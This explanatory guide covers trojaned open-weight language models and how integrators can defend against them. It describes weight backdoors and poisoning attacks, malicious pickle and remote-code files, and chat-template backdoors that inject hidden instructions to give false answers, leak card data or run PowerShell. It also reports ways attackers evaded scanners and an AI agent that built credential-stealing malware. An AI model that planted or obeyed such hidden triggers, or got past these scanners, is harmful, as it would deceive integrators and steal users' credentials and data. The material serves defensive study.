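# Practical defences against trojaned pre-trained language models: checking where a model comes from and building it safely into a system

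## What is a trojaned pre-trained model, and how does it reach an organisation's system?

A pre-trained language model is a neural network that its maker has already trained on a very large body of text, so that others can adapt it to their own tasks without repeating that training. A trojaned model works as its publisher describes on almost every input, but when a particular condition holds, it does something else that an attacker chose in advance. Security researchers use both "trojan" and "backdoor" for this hidden behaviour. The condition that activates it is called the trigger, such as a word, a phrase, a topic or a date. The target behaviour is what the model then does, which can be as minor as mislabelling a comment or as serious as writing insecure code or sending an email that nobody asked for.

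Most organisations that use language models download a checkpoint instead of training their own model. A checkpoint contains a model's saved weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the files a computer needs to load and run it. Organisations usually get checkpoints from a model hub such as Hugging Face, a public site where companies, universities and individuals upload their models. An organisation that builds on such a download is an integrator, and the complete application around the model is the host system.

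### From the hub to the running system

Suppose a hospital group wants software to sort incoming letters by urgency and picks a medical language model from a hub. The model's publisher controlled the training data, the training run and the uploaded files. The hub controls who may publish under which name and what automatic checks an upload must pass. At this stage, the hospital group controls only what it downloads.

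The hospital then loads the model. A software library on the hospital's machine reads a configuration file, builds the network the file describes and fills it with the weights. Some models have a structure that the library does not support, so their publishers supply their own Python files, which the library runs if the user allows it. The publisher's code can therefore run on the hospital's machine before the model receives any text.

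The hospital now fine-tunes the model, which means it continues the training on its own labelled letters and changes some or all of the weights. The hospital chooses the data and the method, but it starts from weights that someone else made, and this alone can be dangerous. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe fine-tuning on private data as standard practice. They found that the provider of an open model could plant a trojan in it and later extract a customer's fine-tuning data only by querying the fine-tuned model. They tested four popular models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

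Adapting a model takes less computing power with an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while leaving the original weights unchanged. LoRA is the best-known kind. Adapters are also shared on hubs, so an adapter may come from a second outside party. The security company AISLE built trojans in this form for a demonstration. Its *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that the company trained one adapter for each of five open-weight models, and that each model behaved normally outside the trigger setting.

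Quantisation often follows. It stores the weights at lower numerical precision, say 4 bits per number instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. This changes the file completely but alters the model only slightly. An integrator can quantise the model itself or download a copy that a volunteer has quantised, in which case the volunteer has also had control of the weights.

Last, the hospital deploys the model, on its own machines or with a hosting company, and connects it to documents, databases and perhaps an email account. Its inputs then come from patients, staff and correspondents, and anyone who can get text to the model may be able to supply a trigger. Running everything in-house does not change this, because any behaviour stored in the weights is downloaded with them. Many Western firms run Chinese open-weight models on their own hardware to keep their data in-house.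 Kaplan (2026) objects in *The Mole in the Model* that this treats the network as the threat, when it is the agent built on the model that has access to the tools.

### Where the question comes from

Researchers were studying malicious pre-trained models before today's chatbots existed. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, found that 2,220 of 16,167 machine-learning repositories active on GitHub in 2016, over 13.7%, used at least one of five popular image models. They built malicious versions of reusable models and put them into four kinds of system: skin cancer screening, speech recognition, face verification and autonomous steering. They changed a small subset of each model's weights so that the system would give the wrong answer for one chosen input and slightly noisy copies of it. This succeeded 97% of the time in the face verification system.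 The attacker did not know what the victim would build around the model or how they would tune it, and in the skin cancer case 73% of the malicious models still worked across a variety of system designs.

Ji and colleagues also described a dilemma that defenders have worked on since. If a model comes from a reputable source, the integrator has to authenticate it by checking that the file is the one the source released. A model from an unknown source has nothing to be authenticated against, so the integrator has to vet the model itself. A third strategy is careful system design, which they called more principled integration. They thought such strategies were easy to conceive but hard to implement for any specific system. Vetting, for example, means searching for abnormal changes across the many dimensions of the features the model computes, without knowing what those changes look like.

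Research on trojaned models extended to language models in 2020. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (Kurita, Michel and Neubig, 2020) showed that an attacker could plant a trojan in a language model's weights that still worked after the victim had fine-tuned the model, with rare character strings such as "cf" as triggers. *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attacked three widely used models, BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet, in toxic comment detection, question answering and text completion. Three of the people who wrote the 2018 paper also worked on this one. It repeats the 2018 sentence about remedies being easy to conceive and hard to implement, changing only "ML" to "NLP", so the methods were evidently still missing two years later.

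### The definition

The 2020 paper gives the trojan a definition that carries over to later models. Call the original, benign model f₀ and the trojaned one f. The integrator adds a part of its own, g, for instance a small classifier that turns the model's output into "toxic" or "not toxic". A text x goes first through the model and then through g, so the host system computes g(f(x)). The attacker wants two things at once:

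- On every clean input x, g(f(x)) = g(f₀(x)). The system gives the answer it would have given with the benign model. Zhang and colleagues call this specificity.
- On every triggered input xₜ, the output g(f(xₜ)) has a property φ that the attacker chose, such as "the label is non-toxic" or "the text contains abuse". They call this efficacy.

A trojaned model computes a benign function on clean inputs and a malicious one on triggered inputs. Real attacks meet both conditions only approximately. How well an attack works on triggered inputs is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of those inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Where a modern chat model has no separate classifier on top, g is whatever the integrator has put around the model, and φ can be "the output calls the email tool".

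Zhang and colleagues built a threat model around this definition, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker may change the weights but leaves the architecture alone, because anyone who compared the model with its specification would notice the change. The attacker has a small sample of data from the victim's task, 2.5% for example, or uses similar data instead. As in 2018, the attacker does not know what g is, or whether the victim will fine-tune the whole system or only part of it. Zhang and colleagues state that the threat applies only when the victim cannot verify the model's source, but they add that many specialised models, such as biomedical ones, come from third parties without a verifiable identity, and the hospital's model could well be one of them.

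Their triggers were also harder to discover by chance than "cf". A rare string looks odd in a sentence, so they used combinations of ordinary words. Some trojans fire only if two chosen words both occur, others only if exactly one of them does. In one example, a sentence containing "frozen" and "forest" is added to a passage about eye damage after a solar eclipse. The text reads as slightly strange English, and the trojaned model continues it with insults. At first, either word of a two-word trigger was likely to set off the trojan on its own, so the researchers had to add training examples that contained only one of the words and no trojan behaviour.

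### Why ordinary tests miss it

An accuracy test runs the system on thousands of inputs with known answers and counts the errors. Nearly all those inputs are clean, and a trojaned system is designed to give the same answers as the benign one on clean inputs. The accuracy of the two systems can therefore differ by at most the share of test inputs that contain the trigger. If the trigger is a pair of words that occur together in one letter out of 100,000, a test on 10,000 letters has roughly a one in ten chance of including a triggered letter, and a single such letter would change the measured accuracy by at most 0.01 percentage points.

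Measuring accuracy on ordinary inputs is unlikely to reveal a trojan. In the speech recognition system that Ji and colleagues attacked, the benign and malicious versions differed in accuracy by less than 0.2% on such inputs, a gap that random starting values or the order of the training data can easily produce. Testing suspicious words one at a time also does little to expose the trojan if the attacker has trained the model to ignore each half of the trigger on its own.

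Some evidence suggests that cruder trojans change a model's benchmark scores. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on a few hundred models trojaned for the experiment. Their scores on three standard benchmarks barely moved, but their scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, changed much more. This is probably of little use for detecting trojans, because legitimate fine-tuning can shift such scores too, and an integrator who downloads a model from a stranger often has no earlier version to compare it with.

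### Three places for harm, two ways in

The trojans described so far are in the weights, but a checkpoint is a bundle of files, and other parts of it can also be harmful. Microsoft's security team distinguishes tampering with a model's weights from tampering with its code, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). Tampering with the settings should count as a third category.

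Harmful code is the most familiar of the three. It runs when someone loads the model and, like other malware, can steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker, even if the network itself is sound. Settings are small text files that determine how the model runs. The important one here is the chat template, a short script that joins the operator's instructions and the user's messages into the single string that the model receives. An attacker who alters the template can add an extra instruction when a certain word appears, without changing the weights. The third kind is a trojan in the weights themselves. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. The instruction is stored across billions of numbers, so there is no malicious line of code for a virus scanner or a human reviewer to find.

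Each place needs its own check, because a clean malware scan gives no information about the weights, and a test of the weights does not cover the template.

An attacker's simplest route is to upload an altered copy of a genuine model, either under a name that people will mistake for the original or by breaking into the real publisher's account. CSO Online (2026) reported on a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI release, with a nearly identical description, and contained code that delivered password-stealing malware to Windows machines. The repository showed 244,000 downloads before its removal, though that number was most likely inflated. In PoisonGPT, an older demonstration that AISLE describes, the harm was instead in the weights of an impostor model on the hub, which produced false statements.

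The other route is through training. A publisher may plant the trojan knowingly, or an outsider may slip poisoned examples into data that an honest publisher later collects. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) cites attacks at each of the main stages: pre-training on bulk text, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and training on human feedback. According to Anthropic, a few hundred documents can be enough. Poisoned data affects only the weights, whereas a tampered upload can carry harm in all three places. But poisoning gives the attacker an advantage over tampering, because the publisher really did release the files and a check of their origin will find nothing wrong.

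Both routes remain open after a project begins. The 2018 and 2020 papers both describe updates as a second way in, because integrators are tempted to install a new version of a model without inspecting it as they did the first.

### What an attack costs now

The attack of 2018 needed a purpose-built procedure for finding which weights to change. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, who lectures in cybersecurity at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the software-security company Semgrep, planted a backdoor with ordinary fine-tuning. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, a French press report, quotes her account in translation. She first tested something harmless, whether she could make a model write JavaScript names in one style when the instructions asked for another. She found this very easy and went on to a real backdoor. Digital Trends, following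 The Register, reported that ten poisoned examples were enough to make the model produce code with a flaw that lets outsiders run commands on the machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than 100 dollars. Larger models proved easier to poison than small ones.

The press accounts give no model name or attack success rate and mention no trigger. If the model wrote vulnerable code on every request, an ordinary code review would soon catch it, and the model would fail the first of the two conditions above. A demonstration by the security firm ProjectDiscovery comes closer to the definition. According to *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a personal blog post by slabb, the firm spent under 50 dollars on a model with 7 billion parameters and ran it inside a coding agent, where it worked normally on every request until one phrase made it steal credentials.

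The LessWrong post calls such cheap fine-tuning attacks unrealistic and thinks it unlikely that a model attacked so naively would go into production. This may be right for a large laboratory that tests its own models at length. It is less reassuring for the hospital, which takes a stranger's fine-tuned model from a hub and, like the developers Ji and colleagues described, has neither the time nor the tools to vet it.

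Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) acknowledges that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. The only publicly known trojans in model weights are researchers' demonstrations. However, no method reliably detects such trojans, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no real attacks have occurred. Malware in uploads, by contrast, is well documented, and The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) counts hundreds of malicious entries on two large hubs.

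Semgrep complains that buyers of ordinary software can always fall back on reverse engineering, taking a program apart to learn what it does, while buyers of a model have no comparable option. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that the problem is integrity, not the lack of reverse engineering. Its remedy is a signed record of which model came from which, training that others can repeat, and files that show whether anyone has altered them. That seems right for a tampered upload, but it works against a few hundred poisoned documents only if the record also covers the training data.

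## How can a model file do harm through its code and settings?

A tampered upload can do damage before its network computes anything. While loading the model, the hospital's machine may open the file that holds the weights and the publisher's own Python files, and an attacker can reach the machine through either. Once the model is running, an attacker can act through the chat template, because the software that runs the model passes every conversation through it. An attacker can also hide data in a part of the file that no loader reads.

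### Weights stored as a program

Python programmers often save objects with a module called pickle, and PyTorch, the library behind most language models, has long saved weights this way. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One kind of instruction looks up a function by name, and another calls it. A harmless file needs both, for example to reassemble a table of numbers, but an attacker can name a function that runs a shell command instead. The command runs as soon as someone loads the file.

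The security firm ReversingLabs found two such models on the hub. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), each opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the victim's machine, and both had apparently been online for more than eight months. A single researcher's uncorroborated report, *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026), describes a similar file from March 2026 that was disguised as the language model Qwen2. The repository reportedly contained no weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle, which users downloaded 108 times in three days.

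The safetensors format stores no executable instructions. It dates from September 2022, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). A safetensors file consists of a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each tensor (a block of weights), followed by the numbers. The loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file.

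*PickleBall* (2025) found that downloads of pickle models were still rising among Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Repositories that offered both pickle and a safer format reached 1.70 billion downloads a month, far more than those with only safetensors or only GGUF files (a format described below). Someone who downloads from a mixed repository may well load the safe copy, so the figure probably overstates how often people load pickle files.

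### Code that the publisher supplies

A model repository with safe weights can still do harm if it also contains Python files that the user agrees to run. In Hugging Face's transformers library, which many integrators use to load language models, a settings entry called auto_map points to these files, and the user agrees to run them by setting trust_remote_code to true. The publisher's code then runs with the user's permissions on the machine.

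An attacker tried this route in November 2026. The security firm JFrog described the campaign on 24 November, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises its report. A new account had published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned, whose auto_map entry pointed to code that stole credentials. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template held a third attempt, which tried to break out of the template engine into Python. The code collected environment variables, where operators often keep passwords and keys, and any access token for Kubernetes, a system for managing servers. It then saved the data as a new file in the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, a site that a machine loading models has to reach anyway.

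JFrog concluded that an AI agent called ARTEX had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload the agent's own test run set off the code, which published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account released a model with no weights, and this one drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victim. (JFrog's other finding from late November, 3,501 Hugging Face demo pages that led game cheats' users to a password stealer, did not involve loading a model, as TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* makes clear.)

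Up-to-date tools would have blocked two of the attacker's three routes. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions open pickles in a restricted mode by default, and transformers runs templates in a sandbox, although some inference servers do not. Neither protection affects auto_map, which is designed to run code from the model repository once the user has agreed.

The trust_remote_code check has also failed to stop code that users had not agreed to run. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports three flaws that the firm Zafran Security found in diffusers, a related Hugging Face library. The library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. If the user named no custom code, one version of the loader built the filename "None.py" and ran any file of that name in the repository, although the check had not looked for it. Another flaw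 let an attacker swap the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the load. Hugging Face fixed diffusers in May 2026. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

Some attackers persuade users to run the malicious code themselves. The fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which the previous section mentioned for its inflated download count, had a description that told users to run a script by hand. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the script, loader.py, printed fake training output and then called a function whose name suggested a checksum test. The function fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the attack without touching the repository. On Windows, the command installed a program that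 stole browser passwords, session cookies and cryptocurrency wallets, but on Linux and macOS it failed without any message.

The repository reached its 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the likes came from accounts whose names followed one of two automatic patterns, and it considers the likes almost certainly inflated too. Nobody has published a count of the people who ran the script. Another account had uploaded six more repositories with nearly the same loader on 24 April.

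### Instructions in the chat template

The chat template looks like formatting, but it is a program. Its language, Jinja2, has conditions, loops and text functions, and the inference engine (the software that runs the model) executes the template for every request. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed how much an attacker can do with fewer than ten added lines. Call the original template T, the conversation m, the trigger phrase τ and the hidden instruction π. The poisoned template T′ then works as follows:

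- If the user's latest message contains τ, T′(m) is T(m) with π placed in front of it as a system instruction.
- Otherwise, T′(m) = T(m).

The template puts the hidden instruction before the operator's own, in the position that chat models learn to obey most. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same string as it would from the unmodified template, so its answers don't reveal the hidden instruction. However, anyone who opens the template can usually see the trigger in plain text.

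Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They tested each model with the clean and the poisoned template, with and without the trigger, on 500 factual questions per condition. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction in the poisoned template was to give plausible but incorrect answers. When the poisoned template and the trigger were both present, mean accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. In one incorrect answer, a model said that Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

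Under attack, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters got almost every answer wrong, while Qwen3 with 4 billion still got 67.6% right. Within the Llama and Qwen 2.5 families, larger models were less accurate under attack. This fits the researchers' view that models that follow instructions better are easier to exploit, but they acknowledge that they have not shown a causal link.

In another test, the hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address in the model's answers. The attack success rate averaged 90% when the address was visible, 81% when it was inside an invisible comment and 67% when it was encoded. Three of the models gave similar results on four inference engines, which is unsurprising because each engine executes the template in the file.

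The results with agents, models that can use tools, are more worrying for an integrator. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, the attack success rate was 61% for Mistral 8B, 69% for GPT-OSS 20B and 19% for Qwen3 8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. Qwen3 often used up its output budget while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's task, so its lower rate is not a sign of resistance. AgentDojo's own defence, which marks text from outside sources so that the model treats it as data, made no difference because the hidden instruction did not come from outside. On a second benchmark, a stricter defence cut the rate for Mistral 8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

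The trigger can also come from somewhere other than the user. In one demonstration, a shopping agent's template reacted to the words "Card Number" and "CVV", which appear on any checkout form. In all four trials with a checkout, the agent sent the fake card details to the researchers' server before filling in the form, then completed the purchase normally. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack on chat models that sort text into categories. Pillar Security points out that private model stores often take in models from public hubs, so using a private store is not enough protection by itself.

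Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models on personal computers, replied that users are responsible for the models they download.

### Bytes after the last tensor

Attackers were using the method in GGUF files by November 2026. GGUF packs a model's weights, settings and template into a single file, and volunteers use it for most of the quantised copies on Hugging Face. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files there in April 2026. A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of settings, then lists the tensors and their positions, and ends with the weights. The engine finds the tensors by their listed positions and ignores anything after the last one, so an attacker can append an entire program there without affecting the model.

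Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. 黃's Hong Kong press report, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, gives a figure of 2,807 downloads by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five models.

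ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that an account called Mir2k uploaded two poisoned model files, which were downloaded 1,946 times in total. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer and could steal passwords and record keystrokes. In one file, half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. In the other, compression removed every pattern that antivirus software recognises. No software that runs models reads these bytes, so the attacker used each model's template to get the program started. Both templates were harmless until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command tool. If a user pasted the command into PowerShell,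 it unpacked and started the program.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had nothing after the last tensor. When a message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system directive ordering any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script.

The "2400+ victims" in Düzgün's title is too strong, because Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges. Mir2k files downloaded before 26 November had clean templates, and loading any of the five models was not enough to trigger anything. The number of infected computers is unknown. Five models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but that rate covers only malicious GGUF files that this scan could recognise. It doesn't include repositories with harmful pickles, harmful Python code or trojaned weights.

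Safetensors removes this hiding place because its loader rejects any file that the listed tensors do not fill exactly. The loader does not check the template, which is stored in a separate text file next to the weights.

### How much file scanners catch

Hugging Face scans uploads by default. It uses the antivirus engine ClamAV, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware*, and Fogel and colleagues also list scanners from Protect AI and JFrog and a check for dangerous pickles. Antivirus engines mostly look for known malware, and the attackers in that article's Android campaign got round this by producing a new variant of their program about every 15 minutes.

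A pickle scanner reads the instructions in the file without executing them and compares the function names with a list of dangerous ones, such as Python's exec. The two ReversingLabs models evaded Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, because their makers had damaged the files just after the malicious instructions. Picklescan stopped with an error at the damage and did not report the dangerous functions before it. Python executes a pickle's instructions in order, so on a victim's machine the attack would have run before Python reached the damage. Hugging Face has since improved the tool.

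Other scanners take different approaches, with very different errors. *PickleBall* works out which functions a given library legitimately needs and blocks all others. ModelShield, the tool that *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents, watches what a file does when it runs. That paper compared several tools on 84 malicious and 252 benign pickle files:

| Tool | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
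|---|---|---|
| PickleBall | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20%) |
| ModelShield | 37 of 84 (44%) | 0 of 252 |
| DynaHug | 0 of 84 | 252 of 252 |

DynaHug had learned normal behaviour only from text-generation models, and it classified everything in the test as abnormal. ModelShield's miss rate is overstated, because some of the files it missed did nothing harmful when they ran and one contained no malicious code. The samples are also small. *DITTO* (2026) assembled a larger benchmark of 1,051 pickle models, but only 92 are malicious. An integrator can conclude that a clean scan leaves real risk and that a strict scanner will reject a fair number of good models, but the exact percentages will not carry over to future malware.

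Scanners also don't cover every format that can carry code. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports that in 2024 Hugging Face's scanner flagged only 38% of 13,466 files in such formats, mainly because it recognised only pickle and related formats. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that Hugging Face labelled two malicious test models "Safe" even though none of its scanners could read their format, skops.

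When Fogel and colleagues uploaded their poisoned files, none of the scans covered templates, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Düzgün's free tool gguf-radar now checks templates and trailing bytes. Fogel and colleagues suggest that scanners look for a template that loops over the messages, tests the user's text for a particular phrase and then inserts a system instruction. They admit that an attacker can evade this check by encoding the phrase or splitting up the condition.

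They also offer a tool that compares a downloaded template line by line with the original publisher's. They consider it impractical for a whole hub, because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons and the tool would flag every one. This is much less of a problem for the hospital, which has only one template to compare and can ask someone to read the differences.

### Loading a stranger's model safely

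The hospital should prefer safetensors. If it needs a GGUF file, it can quantise the model itself or rebuild the file with gguf-radar, which drops the extra bytes. It should leave trust_remote_code off until someone has read the Python files, and then allow only the exact version that person read. Any scripts listed in the model's description for users to run need the same review. The hospital should also review the template as code and give the reviewed copy directly to the engine, so that the engine does not use the one in the file. It should first load the model on an isolated machine with no network access and no real credentials.

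Each precaution would have stopped some of the cases and missed others:

| Case | Safetensors only | No unreviewed code | Template read as code | First loading without a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReversingLabs pickles | Stopped | No effect | No effect | Reverse shell blocked |
| Fake Privacy Filter | No effect | Stopped, if the rule covers scripts run by hand | No effect | Malware download blocked |
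| llama-3.2-1b-tuned | Pickle route stopped | auto_map route stopped | Template route stopped | Theft blocked |
| Mir2k | Hidden program stopped | No effect | Stopped, from 26 November | No effect |
| timdedid | File excluded, but the method works with safetensors too | No effect | Stopped | Script download blocked during the test |

A reviewer who read the Mir2k templates on 25 November would have found nothing wrong. That review would have protected the hospital only if the hospital kept the version reviewed or read the templates again before updating.

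Isolation has to be complete, and someone has to monitor attempted connections. A firewall that allows only Hugging Face would have let the code in llama-3.2-1b-tuned send out what it stole through the site, which is why ThreatRoundup advises letting such machines download from the site but not write to it. The fake Privacy Filter hid its own errors, so it would have seemed harmless on a disconnected machine, and the hospital might then have run it on a connected one. A log of attempted connections would have exposed it.

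An isolated trial can expose a harmful template only if the tester's questions include the trigger phrase. A tester would have typed "What is" within minutes, and with a PowerShell tool connected, the agent might have tried to fetch the script. The tester might never have typed "Please answer precisely", and if they had, they would still have needed to notice that a fluent answer was wrong.

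## How can an organisation confirm that it has the files the publisher released?

When the hospital trusts a publisher, it can check whether a download matches the publisher's release byte for byte, which is a narrower question than whether each file is harmful. Cryptographic signatures work well for this, provided that the publisher has signed the files and the hospital knows whose signature to expect.

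### Hashes, signatures and public logs

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The usual one for models is SHA-256, whose output is 64 hexadecimal characters. Changing even one letter gives an unrelated hash. For example, the hash of the text "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so files whose hashes match can be treated as identical.

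The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the reference hash. An attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. Ji and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which many public models did not match their own published hashes, which suggests that few people compared hashes in the early years.

A digital signature ties a hash to its publisher. The publisher generates two linked keys, keeps the private one and gives out the public one. It uses the private key to compute a signature σ = Sign(private key, hash). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, hash, σ), which succeeds only if the hash is unchanged and σ came from the matching private key. Signing software works on the short hash instead of the file, as *Sentry* (2025) describes, so the signing step itself takes the same time whatever the model's size.

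Users still have to know that a public key belongs to the publisher, and the publisher has to keep the private key secret for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project described in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025), was designed to avoid long-lived keys. The publisher's software creates a new pair of keys and logs in with an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate, typically valid for about 10 minutes, that links the new public key to that login. The software signs the files with the private key, which is then no longer needed.

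Sigstore also records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but allows no changes to old ones. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one root hash remains, forming a Merkle tree. To prove that an entry is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and a user recomputes the root from the entry and these hashes. For a log of about a million entries, the proof contains 20 hashes.

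A thief who gets into the publisher's account can still sign a malicious model, but the signature must appear in the public log, where the publisher can find it. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The log helps only if someone at the company monitors it.

### Signing a three-file checkpoint

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has turned these parts into a standard for models called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out the format, and a free tool called model-signing implements it. The procedure has five steps:

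1. The publisher's tool hashes each file. It can split a large file into chunks C₁ to Cₙ, by default 1 GB each, and compute H(H(C₁)‖…‖H(Cₙ)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins strings end to end. Several processors can then share the work.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers every file.
4. The publisher uploads the signature in a separate file beside the model. With Sigstore, this file also contains the certificate and the proof of the log entry. The model's own files stay as they were.
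5. The user's tool checks the signature against an identity that the user has specified, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

Suppose the hospital downloads a checkpoint of three files, and someone has added a hidden instruction to the chat template on the way. With invented hashes, cut to eight characters, the comparison looks like this:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the download | Result |
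|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 7c1e09b4 | 7c1e09b4 | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | a94f6d20 | 03d8e57c | Mismatch |
| model.safetensors | e25b8813 | e25b8813 | Match |

The tool rejects the whole model if it finds a single mismatch. The attacker could edit the manifest to list 03d8e57c, but then the publisher's signature would no longer match the manifest. The attacker could also sign the edited manifest with their own account. That signature would be valid, and the check would fail only because the hospital told the tool to expect the publisher's identity. A hospital that checked only for a valid signature would accept the attacker's version.

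The example also depends on the manifest including the template. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested the common practice of signing only some of the files, such as the weights, and found that it did not protect against an attack through templates and auxiliary files. Signing and checking the entire release would prevent the attack, but the paper describes this as rare on open hubs, where people treat templates as editable. The hospital should also reject a folder that contains files missing from the manifest, because an extra file can be the harmful one, as the "None.py" flaw in diffusers showed.

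*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises publishers to sign a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before release. It advises users to verify the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

### File size and number formats, the objections of 2018

Ji and colleagues considered signatures the obvious way to authenticate a model but raised two difficulties. They thought signing and checking would be slow because models were already gigabytes in size. Platforms also store numbers differently, for example in 16 or 32 bits, so a converted model no longer matches the original.

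A model's size now mostly affects how much time to schedule for hashing its files. Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed large open models on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. Hashing the repository for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, about 30 GB, took 1.05 seconds, and hashing the one for the 405-billion-parameter version, about 2,276 GB, took 32 minutes. Signing added about half a second regardless of size, and verifying the signature added about 6 milliseconds to the hashing time. The one-second figure is optimistic because a server with that much memory can read a 30 GB model partly from memory instead of disk. At 125 MiB per second, a modest disk speed, reading the same files would take about four minutes.

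An integrator can avoid most of that delay by hashing the model as it downloads. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured downloads at about that disk speed. Hashing a 140 GB model while it arrived added less than 0.1% to a 37-minute download. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read everything from disk again. CoSAI's second check, just before loading, would presumably add a similar delay each time for a model of that size, unless the software hashes the weights as it loads them.

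Differences in number format still make verification difficult, and quantisation has made the problem worse. The signature on the original model cannot cover a quantised copy, because the bytes differ. In 2018 Ji and colleagues suggested that publishers authenticate a separate version for each platform. In practice, a volunteer often makes the quantised copy, and the original publisher has signed nothing about it.

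In principle, the hospital could repeat the volunteer's conversion and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face give enough information to do this. Two contained no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded the full build environment, meaning the software version, compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the conversion.

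Some compilers fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently and may lead the quantiser to choose a different scale for a whole block of weights. With default settings, two kinds of processor produced different files for three of the four formats tested. Disabling the fusion made the files match across processors in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model tested.

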